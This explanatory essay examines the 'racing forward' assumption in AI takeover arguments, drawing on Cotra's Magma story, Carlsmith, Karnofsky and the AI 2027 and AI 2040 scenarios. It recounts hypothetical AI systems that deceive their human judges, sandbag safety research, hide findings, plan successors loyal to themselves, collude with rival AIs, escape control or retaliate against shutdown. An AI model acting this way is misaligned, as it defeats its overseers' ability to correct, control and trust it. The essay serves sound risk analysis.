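# The "racing forward" assumption: whether an AI developer keeps training the most capable model it can

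## What does it mean to assume that a developer races forward?

The "racing forward" assumption, a premise in arguments about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence, is that the companies building AI will keep trying to train the most powerful models they can, and will not stop while those models are still too weak to overpower humanity. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, named the assumption in July 2022, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She uses "AI takeover" to mean an uprising or coup in which AI systems seize control from humans. Many other accounts of how AI could go catastrophically wrong rest on the same assumption, often without naming it.

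People use the word "racing" to mean several different things, and much of the disagreement about the assumption comes from confusing them. Telling them apart requires knowing something about how a developer builds a model and at which points it could stop.

### How a developer makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest reached so far. Today's frontier models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that a training algorithm adjusts these connections when the model makes mistakes, so the model learns tasks from examples rather than from hand-written instructions. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

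Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns from a very large body of data, typically by predicting what comes next in it. The developer then refines the model in post-training. One important method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a human judge or an automatic check (such as whether a program runs) scores the attempt, and the algorithm shifts the model towards behaviour that scores well. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models use more computing power while they work on an answer, although more computing power in pretraining still helps. So a developer could not hold its models at a fixed level of ability just by declining to build a bigger one.

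After training, the company can release the model to customers. It can also use the model internally, including for AI research, which is called internal deployment and can matter long before any release. Cotra explained why on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, in an interview that host Rob Wiblin dates to 20 October 2025. If an AI agent is good enough at AI research, the company can use it to go much faster internally, and other dangerous abilities may then arrive sooner than outsiders had expected.

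At any of these stages a developer might reach a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has said it will add safeguards, hold back or stop. An example would be the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. A developer can still race forward if a threshold leads only to extra safeguards, but not if it ends capability training for good at a level too low to endanger humanity.

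### Cotra's definition and its two companions

Cotra's essay follows a single imagined company, Magma, which trains a single model, Alex, to do the work a scientist could do from a desk, in fields such as chip design, biotechnology and machine learning itself. She argued that an AI takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions all hold:

- Racing forward. AI companies push hard to build the "most powerful and world-changing models" within their reach, and do not pause before those models could defeat all of humanity combined, if the models were so inclined.
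- Human feedback on diverse tasks scales far. This is Cotra's name for training one model on a wide variety of difficult tasks by reinforcement learning, with human judgements as a central part of the score. She assumed that larger models and harder tasks are enough to produce systems that advance frontier science on their own and then go on improving, with no change in the basic strategy.
- Naive safety effort. The companies work hard to make their models behave well in day-to-day situations, but take only the most basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

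These assumptions are easy to confuse. Racing forward is about what a company attempts, and an attempt can fail. Cotra allowed that the training method might not work at all, for instance because the necessary model would cost too much or because nobody could produce tasks that were hard and varied enough. The assumption about scaling adds that Magma's attempt succeeds.

A company can also race forward without being careless. It could push for the greatest possible capability and spend heavily on preventing a takeover at the same time. Cotra suspected, though, that racing and carelessness would go together in practice. If companies race, the least cautious may pull ahead, and the assumption of naive safety effort may then be "effectively accurate" even if most companies are more careful than that.

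Cotra's definition also doesn't require a rival, though competition could cause a developer to race forward. A monopolist would be racing forward if it trained its models past the dangerous level without stopping. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and a co-author instead use "AGI Racing" for the view that major actors, especially powerful nations, serve their own interests by speeding up development to reach AGI before their competitors. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI with abilities as broad as a human's.) They argue that this view is wrong. Even if they are right, the major actors could race anyway, out of error, ambition or fear.

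### What would break the assumption

Three things go into the assumption as Cotra applied it to Magma.

The company, Magma, wants its model to be as generally capable as possible. It designs the training to make the model creative, able to solve problems in unexpected ways and able to make world-changing discoveries. A firm that only builds a model to predict protein structures is not racing forward, even if the model is excellent and the firm works quickly.

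The company also does not stop before Alex reaches a dangerous level of capability. Cotra set that level very high, at the point where Alex could kill, enslave or forcibly subdue all of humanity if it were somehow inclined to. Only ability matters here, so a model that could do these things but never would still counts.

Finally, the company actually trains such a model. What it does with the model afterwards is a further question.

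A developer can pause briefly and still count as racing forward. In the summer of 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier-model development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). By the time that article appeared in early September, the company had released GPT-6 Astra, a model with major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. A pause like this can change when a developer reaches a given level of capability, but unless something else changes too, the developer is still working toward that level.

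The assumption also holds if the developer withholds the model from release. Suppose Magma finishes training Alex, decides that the model is too dangerous to sell, and keeps it on its servers. Magma has still raced forward, because a model that could overpower humanity now exists. Withholding the model might well lower the risk, because Cotra's story depends on a later step in which Magma connects huge numbers of copies to the internet. But her story leaves out the possibility that Alex escapes during training, which she calls plausible and describes as a way in which the real risk is greater than in the story.

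A developer clearly violates the assumption if it permanently stops building more capable models. Suppose Magma trains a model that imitates what a person would do in a variety of situations, finds that this earns plenty of money, and never builds anything stronger. Cotra used almost exactly this example to show what she was not imagining.

A long pause near the point where models become dangerous is hard to classify. Read literally, the word "pausing" in her short definition would rule out even a two-week halt, but her fuller account of Magma makes it fairly clear that she meant a more substantial pause. She wrote that many AI safety researchers hoped the assumption would prove inaccurate because labs would push on until they reached a "dangerous zone", then pause and become more careful. So she counted that kind of pause as a departure from racing forward, even though the developer might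 eventually train a model as strong as Alex. Such a pause seems to differ from a short delay in what has to happen before training resumes. A developer is still racing forward if it resumes on a set date or when attention to an embarrassing incident fades, but not, at least for the time being, if it will resume only once it has good evidence that it can control a much stronger model.

Slowing down raises the same difficulty. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in 2026 that no lab had solved alignment (making a model pursue what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". A company could agree, halve its speed, and still build Alex with no better idea of how to control it. For Cotra's purposes, the developer's speed matters less than where it stops and what it has learned by then.

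### A premise and a forecast

Cotra explicitly used racing forward as a premise, something supposed for the sake of analysis, whatever its probability. She adopted it and naive safety effort because they made a good starting point, "not because I believe" that either is true. She did not defend her assumption about scaling, but she thought it plausible enough to be worth examining in detail.

She made this assumption because, when she asked people how likely an AI takeover was, the conversation tended to turn to how humans would respond to warning signs, or to whether anyone would build such powerful systems at all. She wanted to set those questions aside and work out what would happen if nobody took more than the obvious precautions, so that later work could ask what better precautions would have to achieve. Her manager, Holden Karnofsky, did that later work in *Nearcast-based deployment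 problem analysis*, where the same Magma has between six months and two years to take special safety measures before a rival is likely to deploy a comparable system.

Expecting companies to stop in time does not by itself reveal a mistake in Cotra's argument, because her conclusion is conditional and can be correct even if the condition is never met. The opposite error, citing the essay as a prediction of takeover, is probably more common. That prediction needs a separate argument that companies will race forward, which the essay's main line of reasoning does not supply.

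Cotra did make a forecast, and she was "substantially less optimistic" than the researchers who expected labs to pause in time. She wrote that if enormously powerful AI can be built, someone will race to build it, perhaps an authoritarian government, and everyone else will feel at least some pressure to get there first. She thought that people across the world might coordinate to be more careful, but that this would take a lot of preparation and was much more likely if they agreed about the dangers. She only outlined her reasons for pessimism and called the rest outside the scope of the piece, so her forecast is less well supported than the conditional argument she spent the essay building.

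By the 2025 interview, she was also talking about what she would like to happen. She told 80,000 Hours that she hoped for a pause at the brink of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems automate AI research and progress speeds up dramatically. If clear warning signs showed that the world was about to go from automated AI research to vastly superhuman AI in one year, she would want to stretch that to ten or twenty years. She preferred a slow climb to a full stop and restart, since a restart would bring a sudden jump. She also expected companies to face "tremendous pressure" from competitors at just that moment. Wanting developers not to race is consistent with assuming that they do and fearing that they will.

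### One developer, some developer, all developers

The assumption is also ambiguous about which developers race forward. Cotra defines it in terms of "AI companies" in general, tells a story about one company, and forecasts that *someone* will race while *everyone* feels pressure. The assumption could mean that a particular developer races forward, that at least one does, or that all of them do.

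If all developers race, then any particular developer does, and if a particular developer races, then at least one does. The reverse does not hold, so the same evidence can affect each claim differently. If one leading company permanently stops capability training at a safe level, then it is false that this company races and false that all developers do, but some other developer may still race. Refuting the claim that at least one developer races is harder because it requires reason to think that every developer able to train beyond that level will stop short, including governments and companies that do not exist yet.

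One racing developer may be enough for a model like Alex to be trained eventually, provided that it has the means to succeed. But knowing that some developer is racing isn't enough to estimate when this will happen. If the only developer still racing is five years behind the company that stopped, the model is delayed by roughly five years.

The claim that all developers race is usually inferred from the claim that some do, because holding back looks pointless if a rival will build the same model anyway. Cotra's version was weaker, since it held only that companies feel pressure to race, which they can resist. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes something closer to the strong version. It reports that in July 2026 the leading American labs were coming to agree that progress might soon demand a slowdown, and that no lab could risk slowing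 down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to back an international framework able to slow AI development. If the labs are right about their position, any prediction of whether one of them will race forward must also state what that lab expects the others to do.

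## What does the assumption do inside a risk scenario?

In Cotra's story, racing forward mostly explains how Alex becomes powerful enough for its faults to be disastrous. The faults come mostly from how Magma trains and checks Alex. We can see this by going through the story from the beginning and asking at each point what would change if Magma were willing to stop.

### Where Magma could have stopped

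Magma first trains Alex to predict what comes next in many kinds of data, and then to imitate what a person at a computer would do. Cotra gives an example of a company that stops at a model that copies what humans do in a variety of situations. Magma already has something close to that model after these two steps, but it keeps training because it wants a model far more capable than humans.

So Magma moves on to reinforcement learning, with tasks that range from maths puzzles and strategy games to writing software and giving business advice. Cotra expects Magma to choose many of these tasks to teach long-range planning and unconventional solutions, because a company that is racing forward would want both. Her claim that the training works rests on her premise about scaling. She also mentions another possible route to very powerful AI, which the researcher Eric Drexler calls Comprehensive AI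 Services, where many models share the planning and none of them plans well alone outside a narrow domain. A company could race forward that way too, so Magma's ambition leads to a single creative planner like Alex only in combination with the training method.

Alex then comes to understand that it is a machine learning model, how its training works, and what its human judges look for. Cotra thinks this would be about as obvious to Alex as the fact that dropped objects fall. Magma could try to hide the evidence, but she argues that hiding enough of it would destroy much of Alex's economic value. Automating machine learning research is one of the most lucrative things Alex could do, and it requires knowing how such models work. She cites racing forward, together with naive safety effort, as a reason Magma wouldn't try to hide the evidence.

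Alex becomes deceptive for a different reason, which is that human judges make mistakes, so a model can sometimes earn more reward by misleading them than by being honest. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s and rewarding it for keeping quiet about the Earth going round the Sun. She calls Alex's strategy "playing the training game", meaning that it does whatever looks best to the people scoring it, even when that conflicts with what they intended. Magma responds with ordinary precautions, such as more thoughtful judges and penalties for any bad behaviour it finds. These remove the misbehaviour researchers can detect, but Alex still gains from misbehaviour they miss. This part of the story depends on the training method and on naive safety effort, and racing forward contributes only by making Alex clever enough to exploit the judges' mistakes.

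Cotra says that this dynamic would not necessarily be an existential threat if it stayed in the lab and amounted to the kind of flattery and white lies that people use on their bosses and teachers. It becomes catastrophic in her story because Magma connects hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to the outside world and has them do research, including on chips and AI training software. Their results make the copies more numerous and more capable, which speeds up further research. Magma's staff are soon like someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. They can still judge crude outcomes, such as whether profits are rising, but not the decisions behind them. Eventually Alex can get more reward by seizing control of the process that sets its rewards than by continuing to please humans. Cotra thinks most other motives Alex might have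 would also push it to seize control.

In her story, training continues throughout mass deployment because Magma keeps training the copies on the results of their research, though deployment itself isn't strictly part of racing forward. She states the premise explicitly here, saying that she isn't imagining Magma trying to halt Alex's growth and that Magma may not be able to. A company that deployed a fixed version of Alex and kept it away from research on AI and chips would presumably avoid much of this spiral.

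Magma might also get a warning, such as catching Alex bypassing security. Under the naive safety premise, it penalises what it caught and carries on, which teaches Alex to wait until nobody can stop it. Magma could instead shut Alex down, but Cotra says in a footnote that this could be extremely costly under competition. Unless Magma has an arbitrarily large lead, indefinitely refusing to deploy Alex probably just means that someone else deploys a similar system. The racing forward assumption therefore explains why Magma doesn't shut Alex down.

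Cotra acknowledges that the story draws an unrealistically clean break between the lab and the outside world. She actually expected developers to train large models continuously over many years, with no real line between deploying one model and training the next. If she is right, a company could race forward by approving a long series of modest upgrades, without ever making a decision that felt like racing or reaching an obvious place to stop.

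### Separating two disagreements

Someone who says that an AI takeover is unlikely might mean that companies would stop in time, or that the models would turn out fine even if companies didn't. Cotra's premise lets people argue about the second view without settling the first.

She had a practical reason to want this. She had spoken to a few machine learning researchers who thought her picture of how transformative AI would arrive was much more likely than she did, but who thought the risk of building models that seek power was much smaller. Transformative AI is her term for AI that brings about a radically different future by speeding up science and technology. Arguing about how soon such AI would come could not have changed these researchers' minds, so she tried to show that the risk was high *if* it came in this way.

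The premise also lets her examine a company that is responsible in most respects. Ordinary safety training would probably deal with prejudiced speech or an assistant that deletes a customer's code, because those problems make a product hard to sell. Magma could fix them all, sincerely believe it had been careful, and still deploy a model that would eventually take over. If Magma stopped for some unrelated reason in the story, a reader could not tell whether its safety measures were good enough.

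### From a conditional risk to an overall one

The price of this method is that "takeover is more likely than not if these assumptions hold" easily becomes, in the retelling, "takeover is more likely than not". Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, take up the general problem of combining qualitative and quantitative understanding in the analysis of AI risk. For this particular mistake, one line of arithmetic is enough:

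P(takeover) = P(race) × P(takeover given race) + P(no race) × P(takeover given no race)

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that P(race), the probability that developers race forward, is 50%. Suppose also that P(takeover given race), the probability of a takeover if they do race, is 60%, and that the probability of a takeover if they don't is 10%. The race scenario contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% to the overall risk, and the no-race scenario contributes 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%. The overall risk is therefore 35%, well below the 60% that a careless reader would take away.

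Dropping the second branch would also be a mistake. "No race" includes worlds in which every developer permanently stops at a safe level, and worlds in which a developer pauses near the danger point and wrongly concludes that it has solved the problem. The 10% is an average over all of these.

The gap between the two conditional risks determines how much it matters whether developers race. With the numbers above, the gap is 50 percentage points, so each extra 10 points on P(race) adds 5 points to the overall risk. If better safety methods cut the risk given a race from 60% to 20%, the overall risk falls to 15%, and each extra 10 points on P(race) adds only 1 point. Someone who is very optimistic about safety research could therefore reasonably care much less about whether developers race.

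Cotra's "more likely than not" is conditional on all three of her assumptions, so it can't be used directly as P(takeover given race), which also covers cases where the training method fails or companies take serious precautions. For example, suppose (again with invented numbers) that the other two assumptions both hold in half of the cases where companies race, and that takeover has a 90% chance in those cases and a 30% chance in the rest. P(takeover given race) is then 60%, even though the chance in Cotra's exact scenario is 90%. One also can't estimate the probability of each assumption separately and multiply them, because Cotra thought that a race would itself make naive safety effort more likely.

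### Which developers does P(race) refer to?

The answer also depends heavily on whether "race" means that one particular developer races or that at least one does. If five developers each have a 30% chance of racing forward and their choices are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. So there is about an 83% chance that at least one races, even though each will probably hold back. The chance that all five race is about 0.2%.

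This is a good reason to take "someone will race" more seriously than "this company will race". But the 83% depends on independence, which is doubtful because rivals watch each other and live through the same events. With the same 30% for each developer, the chance that at least one races could be anything from 30% to 100%:

- If all five always make the same choice, the chance is 30%. Either they all race or none does.
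- If a shared scare has a 50% chance of happening, and each developer races with a probability of 10% after a scare and 50% without one, the chance is about 69%.
- If developers tend to fill the gap whenever others stop, so that there is always at least one still racing, the chance is 100%.

A warning sign that frightens every developer, or a law that binds them all, makes their choices more alike and lowers the figure from 83%. The figure rises if a leader's decision to stop tempts the next company to overtake it. Competition can also change the 30% itself. If one developer's decision to race puts pressure on the other four, as Cotra expected, their probabilities rise, and an estimate built from five separate guesses would miss this.

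One also cannot simply put the 83% into the earlier formula. That would raise the overall risk from 35% to about 52%, but whoever estimated the 60% risk given a race might have been assuming a race among all the leading companies. The risk could be much lower, or at least come much later, if a single weak developer continues after everyone else has stopped.

### Carlsmith's alternative: a probability for each premise

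Cotra supposed that a company would race. In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, instead gave probabilities to six premises about what would happen by 2070, each conditional on the ones before it.

Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that it would become possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their strategic situation. Given that, he put 80% on there being strong incentives to build and deploy them. He then put 40% on it being much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that do but still look attractive to deploy. He gave a 65% chance that some deployed systems would then seek power in ways that do enormous damage, 40% that this would grow into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity, and 95% that this disempowerment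 would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Raising the 80% for incentives to 100% increases the product only from about 5.1% to 6.4%. So on Carlsmith's original numbers, little of the doubt about catastrophe came from uncertainty over whether anyone would want to build such systems.

Racing forward may still matter, because developers don't always act on a strong incentive. A company might have every commercial reason to build a dangerous model and still hold back, or a regulator might stop it. Carlsmith's 80% for strong incentives is therefore not an estimate of P(race). Much of the uncertainty about what developers do falls under his later premises, where it is mixed with uncertainty about how the systems behave. His product also covers only the route on which all six premises are true,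 so it has no counterpart to the "no race" branch. Still, his method gives every step a number that a reader can reject, which makes it much harder to mistake an assumption for a finding.

### What changed when Karnofsky relaxed the premise

Karnofsky's follow-up pieces kept Magma and its training method but gave the company time to wait. He called his approach "nearcasting", which means answering strategic questions about transformative AI by assuming it arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), Magma's leaders have good reason to think they could build transformative AI within a year. They also have six months to two years of leeway, which Cotra's Magma lacks.

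His Magma has to weigh "action risk", the danger that its own systems seize control, against "inaction risk", the danger that it declines to build them and someone less careful does so instead. Extra time matters mainly because it makes a serious safety effort possible. Magma can use it to search for situations that tempt a model to misbehave, set models with different incentives to check one another, and examine selected pieces of AI-written code with perhaps 100 times the usual effort. Some precautions are slow whatever the budget. Building a secure operating system, for example, could take much longer than patching a particular flaw.

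Karnofsky concluded that the risk was serious but not inevitable. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of takeover in this setting below 10% or above 90%. His verdict is less gloomy than Cotra's, but he relaxed both the racing forward and the naive safety effort assumptions, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the delay alone. Both verdicts are personal judgements rather than calculations from a model.

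Karnofsky's Magma still pursues powerful AI. In his companion analysis of deployment, it keeps improving its systems even after making some of them safe, so that they stay ahead of what less careful developers build. An imagined international agency monitors AI projects and, in an emergency, can urge governments to suppress dangerous ones, by military threat if necessary. Karnofsky dropped the idea that Magma cannot wait, but it still has rivals in his scenario, so it cannot wait indefinitely.

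Karnofsky (2023) reintroduced the race in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, which describes what he expected by default if people paid little attention to these dangers. In the scenario, two employees of an AI company argue about whether to continue. One worries that a much bigger model could lead to disaster. The other replies that the disaster to prevent is a competitor getting to market first. The worried employee suggests regulation for everyone, tighter security and more money for speculative safety research, and each time the colleague answers that rivals or other countries would catch up. The colleague also has a chart on which worrying incidents become rarer as the models improve, but the worried employee thinks the models may just be getting better at avoiding detection.

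In this version, racing forward is no longer something the reader must grant at the outset. It happens for stated reasons, and a reader can dispute them. For instance, the colleague never has to show how close the competitors really are. An invented conversation is not evidence that real companies would reason this way, but it does identify the beliefs that someone would have to check. (The later scenario *AI 2027* goes further and has separate endings for racing and slowing down.)

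### Could assuming a race help to cause one?

Scenarios about a race might make a race more likely. If staff at several AI companies repeatedly read accounts in which every developer keeps racing, they may conclude that nobody else will stop and that holding back would achieve nothing. A widespread belief that P(race) is high would itself raise P(race). Politicians who take a race for granted may also work harder on winning it than on ending it.

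One reply, found in Cotra's essay, is that describing a race helps people agree about its dangers. She doubted that experience would produce this agreement. Developers would train away the misbehaviour they found, and optimists and pessimists could both read the apparent improvement as support for their views. The models would also be bringing large medical, economic and military benefits, which would put people under strong pressure to read the evidence optimistically. If she was right, people have to work out where racing leads before they face the decision whether to race.

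Her story is also specific enough to show what restraint would have to prevent. The copies of Alex that escape human control are working in Magma's own data centre, on research that Magma wants. A rule that only kept dangerous models off the market would not stop them, but a limit on using models to automate AI research might.

This reply is fairly convincing for readers who remember that the race is an assumption. Cotra reminds them several times, but the same essay includes her forecast that someone will race, and a reader who remembers only the forecast may well come away more resigned. She offers no evidence on how readers actually respond. The worry seems strongest for scenarios in which nobody considers stopping, because the reader then has nothing to compare the race with.

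## What happens in scenarios that let the developer slow down?

Karnofsky gave his imagined company time to wait but also made it more careful, so his pieces can't show what waiting achieves by itself. A cleaner comparison would start two stories at the same moment and have the developer race in one and slow down in the other. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *AI 2027*, which tells one story up to a single decision and then gives it two endings. Unlike Cotra, they meant the story as a forecast, though a hedged one. When they published it in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI to arrive, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

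### The vote on Agent-4

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads its field and uses its models mainly to speed up its own AI research. By September 2027 it runs 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4. Each copy is better at AI research than any human and thinks roughly 50 times as fast. Every week, the copies together make about a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress (better training methods, not more computing power).

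Agent-4 is secretly working against its makers. It wants to keep doing AI research and gaining influence, and it plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. The narrator tells the reader this outright, but OpenBrain's staff have only indirect evidence:

- When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get *better* at some safety research tasks, as though the noise had disrupted an effort to do the work badly.
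- Probes of the model's internal activity keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover, sometimes during tasks that give no reason for them. The probes also raise false alarms.
- Experiments on deliberately misaligned models suggest that OpenBrain's training would neither remove this kind of scheming nor reveal it. So the staff could have missed it, but the experiments don't show that it is there.

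The safety team wants to freeze Agent-4, bring back the weaker Agent-3, and use it to design a more transparent system. The company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent, the leading Chinese project, is only two months behind. Then a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. After a public backlash, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, and this committee decides whether to freeze Agent-4.

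The committee hears that Agent-4 may be planning a takeover. It also hears that slowing down would give up the American lead, unless the government sabotages DeepCent (probably with military strikes) or negotiates a last-minute treaty. As a compromise, the CEO suggests giving Agent-4 more safety training and closer monitoring while continuing research at almost full speed.

In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 and its fixes don't work. Agent-4 builds an Agent-5 that is loyal to Agent-4, and Agent-5 gains influence over the people who should be controlling it. It later agrees with its Chinese counterpart to design a joint successor, which kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

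In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain first locks the memory that the copies of Agent-4 share, so they have to message each other in English, which weaker models can read. Dozens of outside experts join the safety team and question isolated copies, which contradict one another. The team learns that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to interpret the inner workings of neural networks and hidden this, planning to use it to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can check. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. OpenBrain goes on to build more capable versions, and humans stay in control.

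The slowdown delays superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) by only about four months. OpenBrain reaches it in December 2027 in the race ending and in April 2028 in the slowdown ending. At that point, some people beg for more time but don't get it, because DeepCent is close behind. By Cotra's definition, the slowdown ending is therefore a borderline case at best. OpenBrain stops to replace a model it can't trust and resumes with better evidence that it can control the next one, but it still goes on to build a model that could overpower humanity.

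### What changes besides the vote

OpenBrain gets several advantages in the slowdown ending that the vote doesn't guarantee, so comparing the two endings doesn't show that the vote alone makes the difference between extinction and survival.

Most importantly, the safety research succeeds. Between October 2027 and January 2028, the researchers catch Agent-4, build a model whose reasoning they can read, and find a training method that gives the next model, Safer-2, the right goals. Slowing down gives them time to try this, but doesn't guarantee that three months are enough. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge making optimistic technical assumptions here.

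OpenBrain also regains its lead by political means. By December 2027 DeepCent has caught up, but the President has already used the Defense Production Act, which gives the US government powers over private industry, to effectively shut down the five trailing American projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The company's share of the world's AI-relevant computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. American cyberattacks later slow DeepCent's progress by 40%. Without these measures, a company that spent its two-month lead on safety might well have stayed behind.

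The outcome also depends on a good deal of luck. Agent-4 doesn't resist when OpenBrain locks its memory. The members of the Oversight Committee could use the AI to seize power, but enough of them vote to keep the 2028 election fair. DeepCent's model is also misaligned, and it betrays China in a secret bargain with OpenBrain's stronger model.

The authors also wrote the two endings differently. They reached the race ending by repeatedly asking what would happen next. For the slowdown ending, they started from the same decision and asked what would be most likely to leave humans in control. Because they were aiming for a good outcome, the story's good outcome is no evidence that slowing down usually leads to one. The endings show one way a race could end in takeover and one way a slowdown could avoid it, but they don't provide an estimate of P(takeover given race) or P(takeover given no race).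 The authors say that slowing down was the better choice, but they reject many other choices in both endings and don't recommend either ending as a plan.

### Too hopeful, or too cheap?

Some critics think the slowdown ending is far too optimistic. One is Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risk of extinction from AI. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he wrote that the race ending was the scenario's only realistic path and that the slowdown contained "wildly optimistic miracles". He was speaking for himself, not for the institute.

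Harms thought that Agent-4 would see the shutdown coming, partly because it would have read *AI 2027*. It would then escape from its data centre in advance, or set up systems to retaliate if anyone switched it off. He also doubted that national leaders would take misalignment so seriously. They are used to managing people, so they would probably ask for better oversight, even though they needed an AI with a fundamentally different kind of mind. He expected that if either country rolled back its models, the other would overtake it.

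One of the scenario's authors called a similar objection about Agent-4's passivity a good one, and had considered it before publication. The author replied that Agent-4 might be superb at AI research but poor at corporate politics, or that the committee might have decided out of Agent-4's sight. The author added that anyone who expects Agent-4 to win that political contest is more or less predicting the race ending. This last point seems to me to concede the objection too easily, because if a model of Agent-4's ability would usually win, the committee's vote comes too late to matter much.

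Harms's objections apply to a slowdown that begins this late. He strongly favours slowing down earlier. He thinks humanity will probably be safe if it reaches 2050 without handing control to AI or causing some other huge disaster. He suspects that only a global moratorium would work, because if just the United States and China paused, people who wanted to continue would take the models to other countries.

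Sergey, in *LessDoom*, had nearly the opposite complaint, that the story understates the downside of slowing down. He argued that an American slowdown drastically increases the chance that Chinese labs win, and that anyone who takes a unilateral slowdown seriously should write out that branch too. He overstated his case in claiming that the endings completely ignore this downside, since OpenBrain does lose its lead. But he was right that neither ending shows what happens if DeepCent gets ahead and stays there.

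A reader answered Sergey that slowing down gives the other side room to slow down too, that the two countries could sign a treaty, and that Chinese leaders may not want to race. The reader added that a misaligned AI kills everyone whichever country builds it. DeepCent's model is misaligned in the story, so the missing branch would probably be a second extinction ending rather than a world under Chinese rule. Slowing down would then have failed to help, but it would have been no worse than racing.

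### One leader or several

Other criticisms concern the number of leading companies. OpenBrain's American competitors start out three to nine months behind, and they matter later mainly because the President takes their computing power. Sergey counted four labs at roughly the same level in April 2025. Harms expected rival models to be less than two months behind the leader, because researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish results.

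Gatlen, who wrote a long response to the scenario, made a similar case and quoted a reply from Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario. Alexander argued that AI progress will become so fast that even a short lead in time becomes a large gap in capability. This fits the scenario's own numbers. If OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, a one-month lead is worth about four years of ordinary progress.

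Gatlen asked why, in that case, DeepCent stays close while OpenBrain's American rivals drop out of the story. Part of the answer is that China steals Agent-2 in February 2027 and pools its companies' resources. But the other American companies together have about half of the world's AI-relevant computing power in August 2027, compared with DeepCent's 10%. If two of them combined forces, or even one obtained OpenBrain's methods, the race would look quite different.

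The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that produced *AI 2027*, later explored this possibility in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In that scenario, OpenBrain has two strong competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, both only one month behind going into 2027. The project made this change because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. The new scenario also changes what happens with the shutdown of Agent-4.

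A company has more to lose by slowing down alone when it has more competitors. But a larger number of companies doesn't necessarily make it harder for a government to slow the whole industry, if they are all in its country.

### Plan A and the alternatives

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments do slow the industry down. It describes "Plan A", which the group calls a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act to delay it until 2040.

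Axios' *First look* reports that the plan centres on a "verified slowdown", an international deal in which companies in several countries scale up slowly instead of racing in secret. AI companies would disclose everything except their model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, so that outsiders could check their safety claims. Development would continue during the slowdown. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary from 80,000 Hours, reports that even in this slower scenario only 8% of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s.

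Plan A's slowdown lasts about ten years, compared with four months in *AI 2027*, and it binds the rivals as well as the leader. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain had to resume because DeepCent was catching up. A verified deal is supposed to remove that reason for resuming.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the scenario's individual authors gave Plan A only a 3–15% chance of occurring. They also estimated a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman's main objection is that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs.

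Kokotajlo largely accepts the description. When a host on a Lawfare podcast joked about assuming that one's policy ideas come true, Kokotajlo agreed that the scenario was a way to present recommendations. He defended the method as "scenario scrutiny", because many ambitious plans prove unworkable once someone thinks through how to carry them out. Both points seem right. A detailed scenario can expose a plan that would fail even if governments adopted it, but it provides very little evidence about whether they would adopt it.

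A signatory could cheat on the deal in this scenario by running a covert project. The AI Futures Project estimated a less than 10% chance that such a project would stay hidden and progress fast enough to win, and concluded that it would not be worth attempting. A reader objected that China could sign the deal, keep a secret project going, and might benefit from the American slowdown even if the project never won.

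Plan A is one of five options that candidates debate in the scenario's 2028 presidential election, according to a summary by SmarterX, an AI education company. The others are:

- Plan B, to fight China with a US-led coalition.
- Plan C, to "burn the lead" by imposing strong safety regulation.
- Plan D, to race to superintelligence under light-touch rules.
- Plan S, to shut everything down with a global moratorium.

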